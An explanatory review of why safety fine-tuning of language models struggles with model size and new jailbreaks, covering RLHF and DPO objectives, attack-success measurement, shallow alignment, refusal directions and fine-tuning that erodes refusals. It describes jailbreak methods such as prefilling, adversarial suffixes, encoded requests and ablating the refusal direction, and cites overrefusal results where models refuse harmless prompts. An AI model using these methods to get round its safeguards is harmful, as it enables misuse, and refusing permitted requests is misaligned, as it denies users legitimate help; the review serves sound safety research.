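# Why safety fine-tuning of language models struggles with model size and new jailbreaks

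## Safety fine-tuning and the four objections to it

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a large language model, once it can produce text, to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, calls fine-tuning on feedback from people or other models the primary method for making answers safer, but argues that it does not necessarily produce a safe model. Chatbots with this training refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, but users and researchers keep finding wordings that get an answer.

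### From base model to assistant

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) divides the training of a language model into three stages: pretraining, instruction fine-tuning and safety fine-tuning. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but no consistent tendency to help or refuse. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns appear in its training text.

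*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the usual account of the next step. It describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked competing answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A small amount of it was enough for the contractors to prefer answers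 from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Safety fine-tuning uses the same tools on different data. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes the supervised version, in which developers collect requests that break their rules, pair each with a suitable response, and train the model to reproduce it. In the RLHF version, people or other models rank a refusal above a harmful answer, and the reward model learns that preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. DPO takes pairs of answers, raises the probability of the preferred one and lowers that of the other, with the largest corrections where the model has the order most wrong. The second and third stages of training are not always separate, since InstructGPT used a single procedure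 to aim for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

### What the training maximises

RLHF and DPO pursue the same objective. In slightly simplified notation, Rafailov and colleagues write it as

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, and y is an answer that the model in training, π, generates for it. The reward r(x, y) is the score of that answer, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The reference model π₀ is normally a fixed copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities π gives to possible answers differ from those of π₀, and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how strongly this difference is penalized, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Without this penalty, the model would drift towards answers that the reward model no longer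 scores accurately, and could end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under π₀ multiplied by exp(r/β). Suppose the reference model is equally likely to refuse a request or comply with it, and the refusal scores 5 points higher. The odds in favour of refusing become about 148 to 1 when β is 1, and about 22,000 to 1 when β is one half. Actual training only approximates this solution, but even the exact solution makes the harmful answer rare without bringing its probability to zero.

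The average also covers only the training prompts. Other prompts affect neither the reward nor the penalty, so the model's behaviour on them depends entirely on how it generalises. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though its training prompts were mostly in English. But the objective contains no term that would make refusals carry over in the same way, and many attacks put harmful requests in a form that the safety data lacked.

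### Measuring refusal

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, formalises this as a process in which an attacker transforms the request into a different prompt, the model responds, and a judge decides whether the response fulfils the original request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under a stated attack, number of attempts and judge. Papers often report the rate without these conditions, which makes it much less informative.

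The same model can have very different attack success rates depending on how responses are judged and how many attempts are allowed. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests, once each, all disguised in the same way. The model gives a stock refusal to 60, carries out 20, and gives garbled or irrelevant responses to the other 20. The success rate is 40% under a judge that searches for refusal phrases and 20% under one that checks the content. Now suppose the tester makes ten attempts per request and counts a request as successful if any attempt succeeds. If every request has the same chance of success on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the rates rise to about 99% with the phrase-searching judge and 89% with the content-checking judge. If instead the same 20 requests are carried out every time and the rest never are, the rate under the content-checking judge stays at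 20%.

Published results vary in the same way. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) put 32 harmful requests to two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and labelled the responses by hand. With no attack, GPT-4 refused 94% of the requests and Claude refused all of them. The best single attack against each model got harmful answers to 94% of the requests from GPT-4 and 84% from Claude. When success meant that any of 28 attacks worked on a request, the figure was 100% for both. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Xu and colleagues report a 79.5% success rate for PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request based on another's answers, against the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. For the same attack and model, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) report 52% in *GUARD-SLM*. The two teams drew their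 requests from different collections, and we can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the gap this explains.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark HarmBench to remove some of this noise. It measures how well models refuse under attack, using 510 harmful behaviours: 200 ordinary requests, 100 that come with background material, 100 that seek copyrighted text and 110 that include an image. They found that changing only the maximum answer length could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of earlier papers, so HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also tested existing judges on awkward cases, such as a response that opens with a refusal and then complies, and many of the judges failed. HarmBench has its own classifier, which *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance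 and Security* (2026) describes as trained to approximate human judgments, with agreement comparable to GPT-4's.

StrongREJECT is another set of harmful requests for measuring attack success. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports the percentage of StrongREJECT requests that get past a model's defences, as judged by the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3-8B. XSTest measures the opposite error, overrefusal. Its prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and the score is the percentage that a model refuses. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* used 250 of these prompts and counted refusals by matching phrases, which misses refusals worded in unusual ways. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on HarmBench and the worst possible score on XSTest, so a result on either means little without the other.

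### Why developers use it

Supporters of fine-tuning argue first that it builds safety into the model's weights. Xu and colleagues call this a fundamental and durable form of robustness, which adds very little overhead when the model answers and needs no second model to check the traffic. In their measurements, CircuitBreaker, a defence that works by fine-tuning, added no tokens to an exchange. LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens requests, added about 636 tokens and 15 gigabytes of memory, and Aligner, which rewrites answers after the fact, added about 2,300 tokens and 30 seconds. For a company that serves millions of conversations a day, those differences determine which defences it can afford. Fine-tuning also helps protect models whose weights anyone can download, because the refusals come with the file, while a user can leave out a separate filter. This advantage is limited because,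 as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* notes, a small amount of further fine-tuning on adversarial examples can undo safety fine-tuning.

Some newer models do resist jailbreaks better than older ones. Xu and colleagues found that 13 attacks succeeded an average of 59% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), but 17% against OpenAI's o1-mini (2024) and 23% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). They suggest that the gains come partly from training models to reason about safety rules before answering, and partly from repeated rounds of testing and repair. It is unclear how much fine-tuning contributed, because their table also lists guardrails among the safety measures for both of the newer models. Qwen3-235B, also from 2025, did no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an average attack success rate of 62%.

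### The objections

The objection about size comes from Wei and colleagues, who argue that making models larger will not by itself fix jailbreaks and may make some of them worse. They trace part of the problem to the training objective, whose KL term keeps the model close to its base model, so the conflict between safety and the habits of pretraining persists at any size. Larger models also pick up abilities that the safety data doesn't cover. GPT-4 could read encoded requests and answered some of them, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

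Other critics object that safety fine-tuning generalises poorly. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* compares current practice to the arms race in computer security, in which defenders patch one attack and leave many similar ones open. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise argues that new jailbreaks appear faster than developers update their models. *DataShield* (2026) adds that a change in the kind of input a model receives may weaken its refusals.

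The worry about lost knowledge goes back to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss they called an "alignment tax". Mixing in updates on pretraining text greatly reduced it. Because they trained the model to follow instructions in general, their finding does not isolate the effect of teaching refusals. Later authors apply the worry to safety more directly. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages earlier abilities, and Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, cite earlier work to support the claim that fine-tuning can reduce task performance and answer quality.

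*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) describes how DPO could cause overrefusal. If every preferred answer in the safety data is a stock refusal, the model may learn to give that refusal to any prompt. The safest model in the paper's experiments, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on adversarial prompts alone causes overrefusal, and proposes mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts that look adversarial.

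Some papers raise several of these objections. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* includes all of them except the one about model size. Mia and colleagues list costly retraining, failure on unseen jailbreaks, overrefusal and reduced usefulness, but their tests are evidence against the objection about size, since the smaller models were more vulnerable overall.

### Three meanings of "does not scale"

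The disagreement about size is partly verbal, because critics use "does not scale" to make different claims. One claim is that larger models are less robust, so the same attacks succeed against them more often. The evidence on this conflicts. Wei and colleagues expect more capable models to have more openings for attack, Mazeika and colleagues found that robustness did not depend on size, and Mia and colleagues found that small models were less robust.

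Another claim is that a larger model might need more data, more computing power or a greater sacrifice of ability to reach the same level of safety. Xu and colleagues use the phrase "significant scalability challenges" to mean that each model needs its own round of fine-tuning, with its own computing power, expertise and data. These requirements would apply equally if every model were the same size, so they do not show that the resources needed grow faster than model size.

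The remaining claim is that larger models do more harm when their safety training fails. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, reports that when researchers removed the safeguards from Llama-3 models of several sizes, the larger models had more dangerous capabilities. Larger models can therefore do more harm even if they are harder to jailbreak. A small model that gives useless instructions in response to one attack in ten may be less dangerous than a large one that gives working instructions in response to one in fifty. The usual attack success rates don't measure this difference. Wei and colleagues, for example, counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy.

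## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

Safety fine-tuning changes a model's output much more at the start of an answer than later on. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this "shallow safety alignment" and argue that it explains why several quite different attacks work. Other researchers have found that the computation behind a refusal depends heavily on a small part of the model.

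### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi and colleagues compared two small chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The chat models refused nearly every instruction, usually with the same opening words. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

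The researchers then made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with the same kind of words. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a forced opening, 16.4% when it had to start with "I cannot", and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rates were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught the models that ordinary text beginning with a refusal seldom goes on to give the help. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model look safe by changing only its first few tokens.

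The researchers gave the chat model and the base model the same harmful answer to each instruction, and measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and never gives harmful content after such an opening. The other 1% of the time it opens compliantly, and it continues harmfully in 90% of those cases. In ordinary use, it gives harmful answers to 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% of harmful requests. A second model opens compliantly 18% of the time but abandons the harmful answer in 95% of those cases, so its rate is also 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.9%. Both models would score the same on a test that uses plainly worded requests. But an attacker who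 can make every answer open compliantly would raise the first model's rate to 90% and the second's to only 5%.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was closer to the model with the 90% rate. Its attack success rate was near zero on plain requests, but it rose to 42.1% when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling, and to 57.0% when they supplied forty. Qi and colleagues trace two other attacks to the same weakness. In one, the attacker adds an adversarial suffix to the request. This is a string found by an automated search, which usually looks for strings that make an agreeable opening more likely. In the other, the attacker samples many answers with varied randomness settings until one does not open with a refusal. The researchers do not claim that every jailbreak works this way.

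They attribute the shallowness to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin to help and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, once nearly all of the model's own answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, training almost never reaches the later part of a harmful answer, so it has little chance to correct it.

To supply the missing examples, they wrote 256 "safety recovery examples", each pairing a harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal followed the request directly, and in the other half it followed a fragment of up to 100 tokens from the harmful answer. They also mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's original answers to preserve its ordinary behaviour. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI before and after this training.

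| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, from 46.3 to 46.6, while its score on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of answers, fell from 51.8 to 49.5. The protection was strongest against prefilling, the attack that the new examples most resembled. The suffix attack still succeeded on almost a fifth of the requests, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed with the new training in mind might succeed more often.

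### How harmful requests get separate treatment

Real requests vary too much for researchers to control every difference between a harmful one and a harmless one. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* therefore uses small models trained on an artificial language, in which each input combines an operator (the task) with operands (what the task applies to). In English, the operator might be "design" and the operand "bicycle" or "bomb". Neither part makes a request harmful by itself, since designing a bicycle is harmless and so is recounting the history of bombs. In the artificial language, the operators were fixed rules for replacing one symbol with another, the operands were strings that followed a grammar, and the researchers labelled certain combinations unsafe. The models first learned to carry out all instructions. Safety fine-tuning then taught them to answer the unsafe ones with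 a single "null" token, which represented a refusal.

The team compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to produce the null token, DPO trained it to prefer that token to the harmful output, and unlearning raised the probability of the null token while directly lowering that of the harmful output. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. After fine-tuning with any of the three methods, the activations of safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning pushed the clusters further apart than supervised fine-tuning did.

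The separation came from a small change to the model's MLP layers, which process the activations at each position in the text. If W is the original weight matrix of such a layer and ΔW is the change that safety fine-tuning made to it, then an input a now produces

Wa + ΔWa

For safe inputs, ΔWa was close to zero, so the layer worked as before. For unsafe inputs it was much larger, and it pointed mostly in directions that W alone could not produce. Later layers therefore received a new signal for unsafe inputs. Adding more than the full amount of ΔW to the original weights made the model with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks, without harming its performance on safe inputs.

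To study jailbreaks, the researchers built artificial versions of the attacks that Wei and colleagues had described. Some inputs combined a safe task with an unsafe one. Others expressed an unsafe task with a symbol missing from the safety data, much like a harmful request in another language. Against a model trained with DPO, the weakest of these jailbreaks succeeded 31.5% of the time and the strongest 97.2%. The inputs that succeeded had activations close to those of safe inputs. ΔW had almost no effect on them, so the model processed them as ordinary instructions.

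This explains how a jailbreak succeeds but doesn't predict which new ones will, because the researchers analysed only attacks that had already succeeded. They found similar clusters in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B when they compared the chat versions with the base versions. But the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

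### Where refusal is stored

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found an even simpler pattern in real chat models. They averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activations. When they removed the part of every activation that lay along this direction, the models became much less likely to refuse the 100 harmful instructions in the JailbreakBench benchmark, and gave unsafe answers. When they added the direction to the activations, the models refused harmless instructions. According to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, the result held across 13 open models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, so the pattern did not disappear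 with greater size. Intervening in this way requires access to a model's internals.

Activations exist only while a model processes a particular input, whereas the weights remain afterwards. In a 2024 study, Boyi Wei and colleagues looked for the weights that refusal depends on. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), they found that removing a specific 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. This shows that refusal needs those weights, but not that they contain everything refusal involves, such as the ability to recognise a harmful request.

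Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute that there is only one refusal direction in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. The older method, subtracting averages, captures every difference between the two sets of requests, including some that have little to do with refusal. The researchers instead used optimisation to search for directions that would make refusal steadily more likely when added and, when removed, would stop refusals of harmful requests without changing harmless answers. The directions they found had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 without intervention, 52.8 after they removed the direction found by the older method, and 56.7 after they removed one of their own.

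They also found whole families of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the b's are perpendicular directions and the λ's are numbers that are never negative and not all zero. Every direction in the cone controls refusal. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers, so the researchers looked separately for directions that stay unaffected when someone removes another, and found several of those too. Removing one well-chosen direction still undermines refusal, as Arditi and colleagues reported. But a defence that monitored only that direction could miss changes in the others.

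Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These covered harmful requests, questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless prompts that the model refused by mistake. The cosine similarity between directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of the 11 had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information.

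Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to one kind. Removing the direction for harmful requests mostly stopped the models from refusing those requests, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that called for a refusal on other grounds. The single direction therefore seems to control whether a model refuses without fully describing how it does so.

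### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular job. A few harmful examples in this later training can remove the model's refusals, and even entirely harmless examples can weaken them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The model's attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training beforehand lowered the starting rate to 0% but gave little lasting protection. After training on the same 100 examples, the rate was 85.7% for a version given 256 extra safety examples and 59.6% for one given about 10,000.

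The training method made a large difference. Those figures come from updating all of the model's weights, which also lowered its MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0. LoRA uses less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, the original chat model's attack success rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples, but it reached 44.8% after 5,000.

One explanation for why fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens refusals is that some of them push the weights in the opposite direction to safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. With one selection method, fine-tuning on these examples still raised the attack success rate to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. Conflict therefore makes the damage worse, but refusals also weaken when there is little conflict.

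Their explanation is that the model still represents the request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn that information into a refusal, which they call a failure of routing. When they translated the activations of successive layers into words, refusal words still grew stronger towards the output, but compliance words overtook them. They also found that after the harmless training, refusals were 11.2 times as sensitive to small weight changes in one part of the final layer, while answers to science questions were only 1.2 times as sensitive. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%, which suggests that the model had little to relearn.

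Two of their other tests are less persuasive. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal. But the final layer directly determines the next token, so this would have worked wherever in the network the damage was. They also made the damaged model start its answers with a refusal, which cut one version's attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9%. Qi and colleagues got a similar effect in base models with no safety training, so this result can't show that anything from safety training survived.

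Springer and colleagues ask why training on, say, mathematics should touch the weights that refusals depend on at all. Suppose a model has a billion weights and its refusals are sensitive to changes in only 100 directions. A random change to the weights would have, on average, one ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Their answer is that training does not move in a random straight line. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

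−t·g + (t²/2)·H·g

Here g is the gradient of the new task's training loss at the start, so training first moves in the direction −g. The matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term may miss the sensitive directions entirely, but the second can bend the path into them. Movement along the sensitive directions then grows with t², and the damage to refusals grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴. Doubling the length of a short training run would multiply the damage by 16, which could explain why refusals seem to hold and then suddenly fail.

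The proof applies only near the start of training, and only if the second term points into the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable under these conditions, but they could not check the second condition directly because it required too much computation. Their experiments give mixed support. Training all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on each of three harmless datasets raised its harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77. With LoRA, two of the three datasets left the score at 1.10. The theory also assumes that the finished chat model is highly sensitive in a few directions, whereas Guo and colleagues found that safety training had made their model about 100 times less sensitive across most layers.

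LoRA doesn't prevent a model from becoming easier to attack when a developer trains it on one task after another. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used LoRA to teach Llama-3-8B to write code, summarise German text and answer science questions, in all six orders. The attack success rate rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order.

If later training weakens safety mainly by changing the first few tokens, protecting those tokens should help. Qi and colleagues tested this with a training objective that penalises changes to the first five tokens much more than changes to later ones. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4% under the normal objective but only to 3.2% under theirs, and the summaries were almost as good. The loss in performance was larger on mathematics, where the model answered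 37.4% of questions correctly instead of 41.7%. The protection was hardly necessary for Gemma, whose attack success rate stayed at about 2% after ordinary training on the same conversations.

### Whether fine-tuning has to be shallow

The small internal changes in these studies are consistent with shallow safety training, which would leave most of a model unchanged. But a small change in the right weights could in principle stop a harmful answer at any point, so the studies don't prove that all fine-tuning must be shallow.

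The objective behind RLHF and DPO doesn't require safety training to be shallow either. Its exact solution depends on the reward for the complete answer, wherever in that answer a refusal comes. Two answers might share a harmful opening, after which one refuses and the other continues. If the one that refuses has the higher reward, the solution raises the odds of refusing at that point, just as it would for a refusal at the start. Actual training can fall short because it rarely generates the harmful opening, or because the reward model gives both answers the same low score. Developers can change both of these without giving up fine-tuning. The safety recovery examples are one way, and methods such as circuit breakers train the model's activations directly.

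Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide some evidence that further fine-tuning can also make refusal less dependent on a single direction. In the original Llama-3-8B chat model, removing the refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals. They then mixed 500 safety examples, most of them refusals, into the training for each new task and recomputed the direction afterwards. Removing the new direction eliminated only 6% of refusals, and the attack success rate was 1.2%. On Mistral-7B the change was smaller, from 42% to 19%. They measured the direction at one fixed layer, so refusal may have come to depend on a direction elsewhere in the network. The training also raised Llama's refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest from 4.8% to 24.9%.

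## Why refusals learned in training miss new jailbreaks

No safety dataset can contain every wording of a harmful request, so a model has to refuse harmful requests that were not in its training data. In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues attribute failures to do this to two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Later papers also use both terms.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

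A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives compete when a prompt makes it hard to refuse without failing at one of the others. For example, an attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction about the opening or style of the answer, and a model that follows it can't refuse in its usual way. Once the answer has started agreeably, pretraining makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. Qi and colleagues later measured this weakness as shallow alignment.

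Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 by adding an instruction to 32 harmful requests, then changing what the instruction asked for while keeping its form. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when told to open agreeably and 6% when told to open with a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when given rules that excluded the usual phrases of a refusal and none when those rules were reversed. The samples are small, since 22% is seven requests and 6% is two, but in both comparisons GPT-4 answered more requests with the original instruction than with the altered one.

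Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn from the web to read codes, unusual formats and obscure styles, while its safety data consist mostly of ordinary sentences. It can then follow a harmful request written in one of these forms but may not refuse it. When Wei and colleagues put harmful requests into a standard text encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% and gave unclear responses to 91%, usually because it couldn't follow the encoded text.

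The strongest attacks in *Jailbroken* exploited both causes at once. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this with compound attacks. Its hypothesis is that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in the safety data.

The evidence for the two causes is mostly indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic had not released the weights or training data of GPT-4 and Claude, so Wei and colleagues could not check whether the successful prompts were missing from the safety data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls their account a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood.

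### What the training objective leaves open

The objective behind RLHF shows why a gap in the data matters so much. It is an average over training prompts, which we can write as

J(π) = Σ p(x) · J(π, x)

Here p(x) is the share of training prompts that are x, and J(π, x) is the model's average reward on that prompt minus the KL penalty. Suppose a prompt x′ never occurs in training, so p(x′) is zero. If two models behave identically on every training prompt, but one refuses x′ and the other answers it in full, the objective has the same value for both and doesn't favour the one that refuses. The same is true of DPO, which averages over a fixed set of answer pairs.

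Prompts that are rare in training affect the training objective J only slightly more than prompts that never appear. If encoded requests make up one in 100,000 training prompts, and refusing each one would gain 5 points of reward, refusing all of them would add 0.00005 to J. A barely noticeable improvement in ordinary answers would raise J by more.

Training still changes what the model does on x′, because the same weights process every prompt. If a training step changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the log-probability of an answer y to the new prompt changes by approximately

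∇ log π(y | x′) · Δθ

The gradient ∇ shows which weights the answer to x′ depends on. If y is a refusal and depends on the weights in much the same way as refusals of the training prompts do, training makes y more likely. If the gradients for x′ and the training prompts are nearly perpendicular, training hardly affects the answer to x′. How similar the gradients are depends largely on how pretraining organised the network, and the fine-tuning objective has no term for that.

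Safety fine-tuning can fail against new jailbreaks even when the definition of harm is precise. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They applied DPO to three models with 7 billion weights each, using about 2,800 questions that invited the word. On 285 new questions of the same kind, the original models avoided it 11% to 15% of the time and the fine-tuned ones 100% of the time. But when the researchers added adversarial suffixes, found using the fine-tuned models' weights, those models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. A larger training set did not fix this.

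A model can follow a clear rule on every ordinary test question and still break it on unfamiliar input. The fine-tuning did make the attack somewhat harder, since the search needed longer suffixes and more steps than it did against the original models. A single word is easier to force out of a model than a page of coherent harmful instructions, so the near-total failure may overstate the risk for real requests.

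### A proof that some prompt will work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt that brings out the unwanted behaviour must exist. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ produces bad behavior, P₊ produces good behavior, and α is the share of P₋ before the model has read anything. A prompt changes these shares the way evidence changes a belief. If the prompt reads like text from P₋, the model's continuation will come more from P₋.

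Suppose each sentence typical of P₋ is, on average, e^d times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. (Wolf and colleagues write β for d, but here β is the strength of the KL penalty.) After n such sentences, the odds in favour of P₋ have grown by a factor of roughly e^(dn). The core of the proof is that this exponential growth eventually outweighs any fixed initial odds against P₋.

To state the result exactly, Wolf and colleagues score the behaviour of a sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ. Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

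(1/d) · [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

With α at one in a million, d at 5 and ε at 0.1, this comes to 3.5 sentences. Making the bad component a million times rarer raises this to only 6.3 sentences.

The theorem assumes that α is above zero. The exact solution of the RLHF objective partly supports this, since it leaves some probability on every answer the reference model could give. Assuming a mixture adds no restriction by itself, because any distribution can be split into two parts mathematically. The assumptions about P₋ are more demanding. It must remain distinguishable from P₊ however much text came before, and its average score must stay at or below γ after every prompt, including friendly ones. Nobody has shown that a real model contains a component like this.

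Wolf and colleagues could not extract one either, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to be disagreeable and used it in place of P₋. About three sentences of text from this copy made the original chat model disagreeable, close to what their fitted values of α and d predicted. They also estimated that d was about five times as large for the chat model as for a model without alignment training. They conjecture, but have not shown, that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

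The theorem applies less directly to practical attacks than the paper's title suggests. It guarantees that a successful prompt exists, but the proof builds that prompt from P₋, which an outsider doesn't have. It also concerns the general character of the output, such as whether it is disagreeable, so it doesn't show that the model will give correct instructions for a particular crime. The theorem covers any method, not just fine-tuning, that leaves α above zero and lets the user write a long enough prompt. Wolf and colleagues extend it to models with a protective instruction at the start of every conversation, and to systems that generate several answers and pick the best. Both measures make the required prompt longer but don't rule it out. A cap on prompt length could in theory protect a model whose α is small enough.

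*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward a model can reach for a given KL divergence from its starting point. This limit concerns how efficiently training improves the model, whereas Wolf and colleagues study what a hostile prompt can undo after training.

### Nonsense strings and fluent rewording

Two automated attacks from 2023 used prompts that differed from models' safety training data in opposite ways. In one, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for adversarial suffixes that, when added to many different requests, would make a model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. They ran the search on small open models, then tried the suffixes on commercial ones. Out of 388 requests, the share for which at least one suffix worked was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's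 PaLM 2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

These strings mostly look like nonsense. Zou and colleagues point out that developers train models mainly against tricks that people would think of, which leaves a vast range of text unlike any safety example. This gap hardly matters in ordinary use, because a person would never type such a string by chance, but an automated search can find one.

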